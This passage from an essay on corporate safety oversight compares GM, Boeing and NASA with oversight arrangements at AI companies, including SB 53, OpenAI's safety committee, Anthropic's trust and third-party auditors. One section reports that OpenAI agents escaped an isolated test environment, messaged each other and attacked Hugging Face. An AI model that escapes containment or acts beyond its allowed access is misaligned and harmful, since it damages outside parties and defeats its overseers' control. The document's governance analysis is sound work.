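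A disclosure duty works badly if the company decides when it begins. GM's investigators delayed theirs by not asking executives to decide whether a defect existed. A duty to report raw events, such as every death in which an airbag failed to open, makes this kind of delay harder. But it also gives the regulator many more reports to read, most of them unrelated to any defect.

### Channels for worried employees

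GM created "Speak Up for Safety" in April 2014, two months after it began the ignition switch recall, to encourage employees to report possible safety problems. The program suits the employees Valukas described as reluctant to raise safety concerns, but not engineers who consider stalling an annoyance rather than a safety problem.

There is little public evidence of what the program achieved. GM recalled about 30 million vehicles in 2014, but Congress, prosecutors and the regulator were scrutinizing it by then, so it would probably have reopened many old cases even without the program. An independent monitor reviewed its recall process for three years, and the government dropped the charges in 2018. This is some evidence that the recall process improved, but little evidence about whether a frightened engineer would now speak up.

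The 2020 law required the FAA to convene an expert panel to review the safety culture of companies like Boeing. The panel interviewed more than 250 people and published its report in February 2024, seven weeks after the door plug blew off. It found a gap between how senior managers described Boeing's safety culture and what other employees saw. Many employees doubted that they could report a concern without retaliation, and some were unsure which of several reporting systems to use. Boeing's reorganization had made it harder for managers to interfere with the authorized representatives, but managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings used for layoffs.

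The panel's findings suggest that a reporting channel can exist for years without gaining employees' trust. Boeing later said that reports through its "Speak Up" system had risen by more than 500% in the first two months of 2024, compared with a year earlier. Employees may have begun to trust the system, or they may have had more to report after the door plug blowout.

A low number of reports is just as ambiguous, since staff may be afraid, satisfied or used to the fault. A company can find out which by inspecting a sample of its work. If inspectors find 20 overheating packs and staff reported only two, the company can ask the people who handled the other 18 what they noticed. The company needs a safer channel if they were afraid to report the heat, but that won't help if they thought the heat was normal.

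### Reviewers who have not grown used to the fault

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority to control the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every waiver. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA set it up in 2005 under the chief engineer, and in 2006 moved much of the authority to the engineering organizations at its centers.

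The early results were mixed. In July 2005, the first shuttle to fly after Columbia lost a large piece of foam from a part of the tank that NASA had reviewed and decided to leave unchanged. The foam missed the orbiter, and NASA suspended further flights. Seven members of the outside group that had checked NASA's preparations wrote separately that some old habits persisted.

A year later, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its top safety official, Bryan O'Connor, put on record that they opposed launching Discovery, because foam might come off another part of the tank. O'Connor had deferred to the shuttle program over the pictures of Columbia. Administrator Michael Griffin heard their objections and decided to launch. Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal, because the crew could have sheltered in the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely, which is weak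 evidence that Griffin was right. But this time the objections reached the person who could stop the launch, and everyone knew who had overruled them.

Reviewers also need information that the group under review hasn't already interpreted. After the Columbia accident, NASA began inspecting the heat shield in orbit on every flight, so engineers no longer had to prove a "mandatory need" for pictures. That change may have done more to prevent another failed escalation than any instruction to speak up.

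### Who tells the overseers of AI companies

AI developers have introduced versions of all these remedies. They help against suppression at the top only if a finding can reach the overseers without going through the chief executive.

| Arrangement | What the overseer can do | Can information bypass the chief executive? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Directors receive employees' reports at least quarterly | Yes, if the staff who run the channel are independent of him |
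| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Halt a release | Yes, if the committee questions staff directly, but its regular information comes through executives |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Make recommendations | No, it reports to him or his deputy |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Appoint and remove four of seven directors | Its power over appointments doesn't guarantee this |
| Outside auditors | Report on safety controls | Yes, if they report to independent directors as promised |

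SB 53, a California law from 2025, requires large AI developers to let certain employees report dangers anonymously inside the company. According to the text on FindLaw, the company must update the employee every month on its investigation, and must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share the report with that person, but the law does not forbid it. The law also does not specify who runs the reporting channel. If the person in charge of it answers to the chief executive, an accused chief executive may well hear about the report before the directors do. A report could also take almost three months to reach the directors, and by then the company may have released the model in question.

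LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* praises the anonymous channel but describes several gaps in the law. The protection for reporting a catastrophic risk covers only employees whose work involves serious safety incidents, and it excludes contractors, who often do safety testing. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An employee may use the anonymous channel in good faith, but she is protected from retaliation only if she also had reasonable cause for her belief, which might deter her from reporting a result she has only partly checked. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, though the employee can also sue. Once she shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove that it would have acted the same way without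 it.

The channel is designed for staff who are afraid to speak up, and it would have done little in the disputed case of the three GPT-4 features. A member of the safety panel who knew how many features the panel had approved would have had nothing to report unless she also knew what Altman had told the directors. The directors could have caught the discrepancy if the panel had sent them its decisions directly.

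### What OpenAI's committee can learn

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee consists of directors of the nonprofit that controls the company. It has stronger powers than NASA's technical authority. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed as part of its restructuring, lets the committee require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. On safety and security questions, its members may consider only the nonprofit's mission, not investors' interests.

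The committee's access to information is more limited than its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is not on the company's own board, but he may attend that board's meetings and receives the same safety information the board does. An executive who withholds a finding from the board therefore withholds it from Kolter too. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the April 2025 policy on severe risks, the committee can require reports from "OpenAI Leadership", which means the chief executive or someone he designates.

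The same leadership makes the final decision on each release. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the model and recommends what to do, but the leadership appoints its members and can decide without it. This is a reasonable way to give a chief executive technical advice, but not to check his decisions. The group's reasoning does go into a written record, which the committee could ask to see in full.

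The California Attorney General's memorandum also provides a way to get information without going through the executives. The company must give the nonprofit reasonable access to its employees, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The committee could use this to question the people who run the tests without the chief executive present. However, most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, so they may be reluctant to overrule the company.

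Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a further condition, that within a year at least two nonprofit directors must not sit on the company's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, appears to be the second such director. He joined the nonprofit's board and the committee in September 2026, and attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Someone with that view is unlikely to dismiss a warning as normal, which is a good reason to have him on the committee.

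Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its powers. Kolter testified at the Musk trial that it had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, and that its requests for more data had caused other delays, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors OpenAI's restructuring. He said nobody had resisted. In September 2026 OpenAI also announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. But OpenAI held that model back voluntarily, so the decision doesn't show whether the committee could stop a release that the chief executive badly wanted.

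An incident earlier that summer tested the committee's information more severely. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain describes a series of earlier signs:

- In May, a team noticed that AI agents that should have been isolated were leaving each other messages, but did not understand the significance.
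- On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to an evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required".
- On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations three days later.

One employee said that "related incidents have been happening for a while", which sounds much more like normalization, or a failure to recognize the danger, than like silence or suppression. Staff recorded and discussed what they saw but did not think it serious enough to stop, so an anonymous channel would probably have gone unused.

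The power to halt a release would not have prevented the attack either, because the agents escaped during testing. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops its models and might have been able to stop the evaluations, but only if it had known about them. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes. A direct feed of incident reports would remove that uncertainty, but the committee would need staff to read the reports. The group found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

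It is also unclear how much independent expertise remains inside OpenAI. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, which the company disputes. OpenAI has been revising the framework itself since August (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A revision could have the advisory group send reports directly to the committee, which would require little new text but have a large practical effect.

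The threat of fines may have weakened developers' safety frameworks. SB 53 lets California fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework, which gives developers a reason to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate framework for complying with SB 53 and European rules, which Not For Private Gain considers narrower and weaker than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The new framework mostly covers models that OpenAI releases to outsiders, whereas the Preparedness Framework also covers models it uses internally. OpenAI might have had other reasons for the difference, but a regulator that wants stronger promises will probably have to specify some of them itself.

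### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies on a Long-Term Benefit Trust designed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trustees can appoint and remove four of its seven directors. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the law scholar Kevin Frazier, who had seen no explicit requirement in the company's prospectus that executives defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

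The trustees can replace most of the directors, which is useful when directors ignore warnings. But this remedy is slow, and the trustees need to learn that a warning existed. The power to dismiss directors does not give the trustees safety test results, just as the power to dismiss Altman did not keep OpenAI's outside directors informed. Anthropic could reduce this problem by having its safety staff report to the trustees, or to the directors they appoint, without executives editing the reports.

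### The auditors due by December 31

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They promised four layers of safety checks: internal controls, a team to verify them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of directors. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes wording under which the committee receives reports from both the auditors and the teams that operate the controls. If companies follow this literally, it is the clearest way in any of these arrangements for findings to reach directors without going through the chief executive.

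*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has agreed to hire its auditor and form its internal team by December 31. SpaceX is now listed in place of xAI. Each company has also agreed to have minimum standards for its controls by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the directors' committee by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and an auditor could start work a month before the company has set those standards.

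*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) points out that the accord creates no new legal requirements. A company could therefore give its auditor a narrow task or end the contract after an unwelcome report. The auditor's independence depends largely on who makes those decisions. A chief executive who hires, pays and dismisses the auditor can influence the report without editing it. The directors' committee should hold those powers instead and meet the auditor without the chief executive present.

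OpenAI has already started something similar. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently evaluate OpenAI's models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The protocols cover discussions with employees, disputes and the publication of results. Access to employees is especially valuable because assessors who talk to the people running the tests depend less on summaries. Publishing the results would also let outsiders check the work, as GM's publication of Valukas's report did.

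The auditors' main task under the accord is to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". That would catch a monitor that someone had switched off, but it might miss a control that works as designed under a standard that no longer counts certain faults as faults. NASA's anomaly reports could have passed such an audit in 1985, even though the booster project did not count O-ring erosion as an anomaly. To catch this kind of failure, auditors would need to see the raw incidents and be free to judge whether the company's standard is right.
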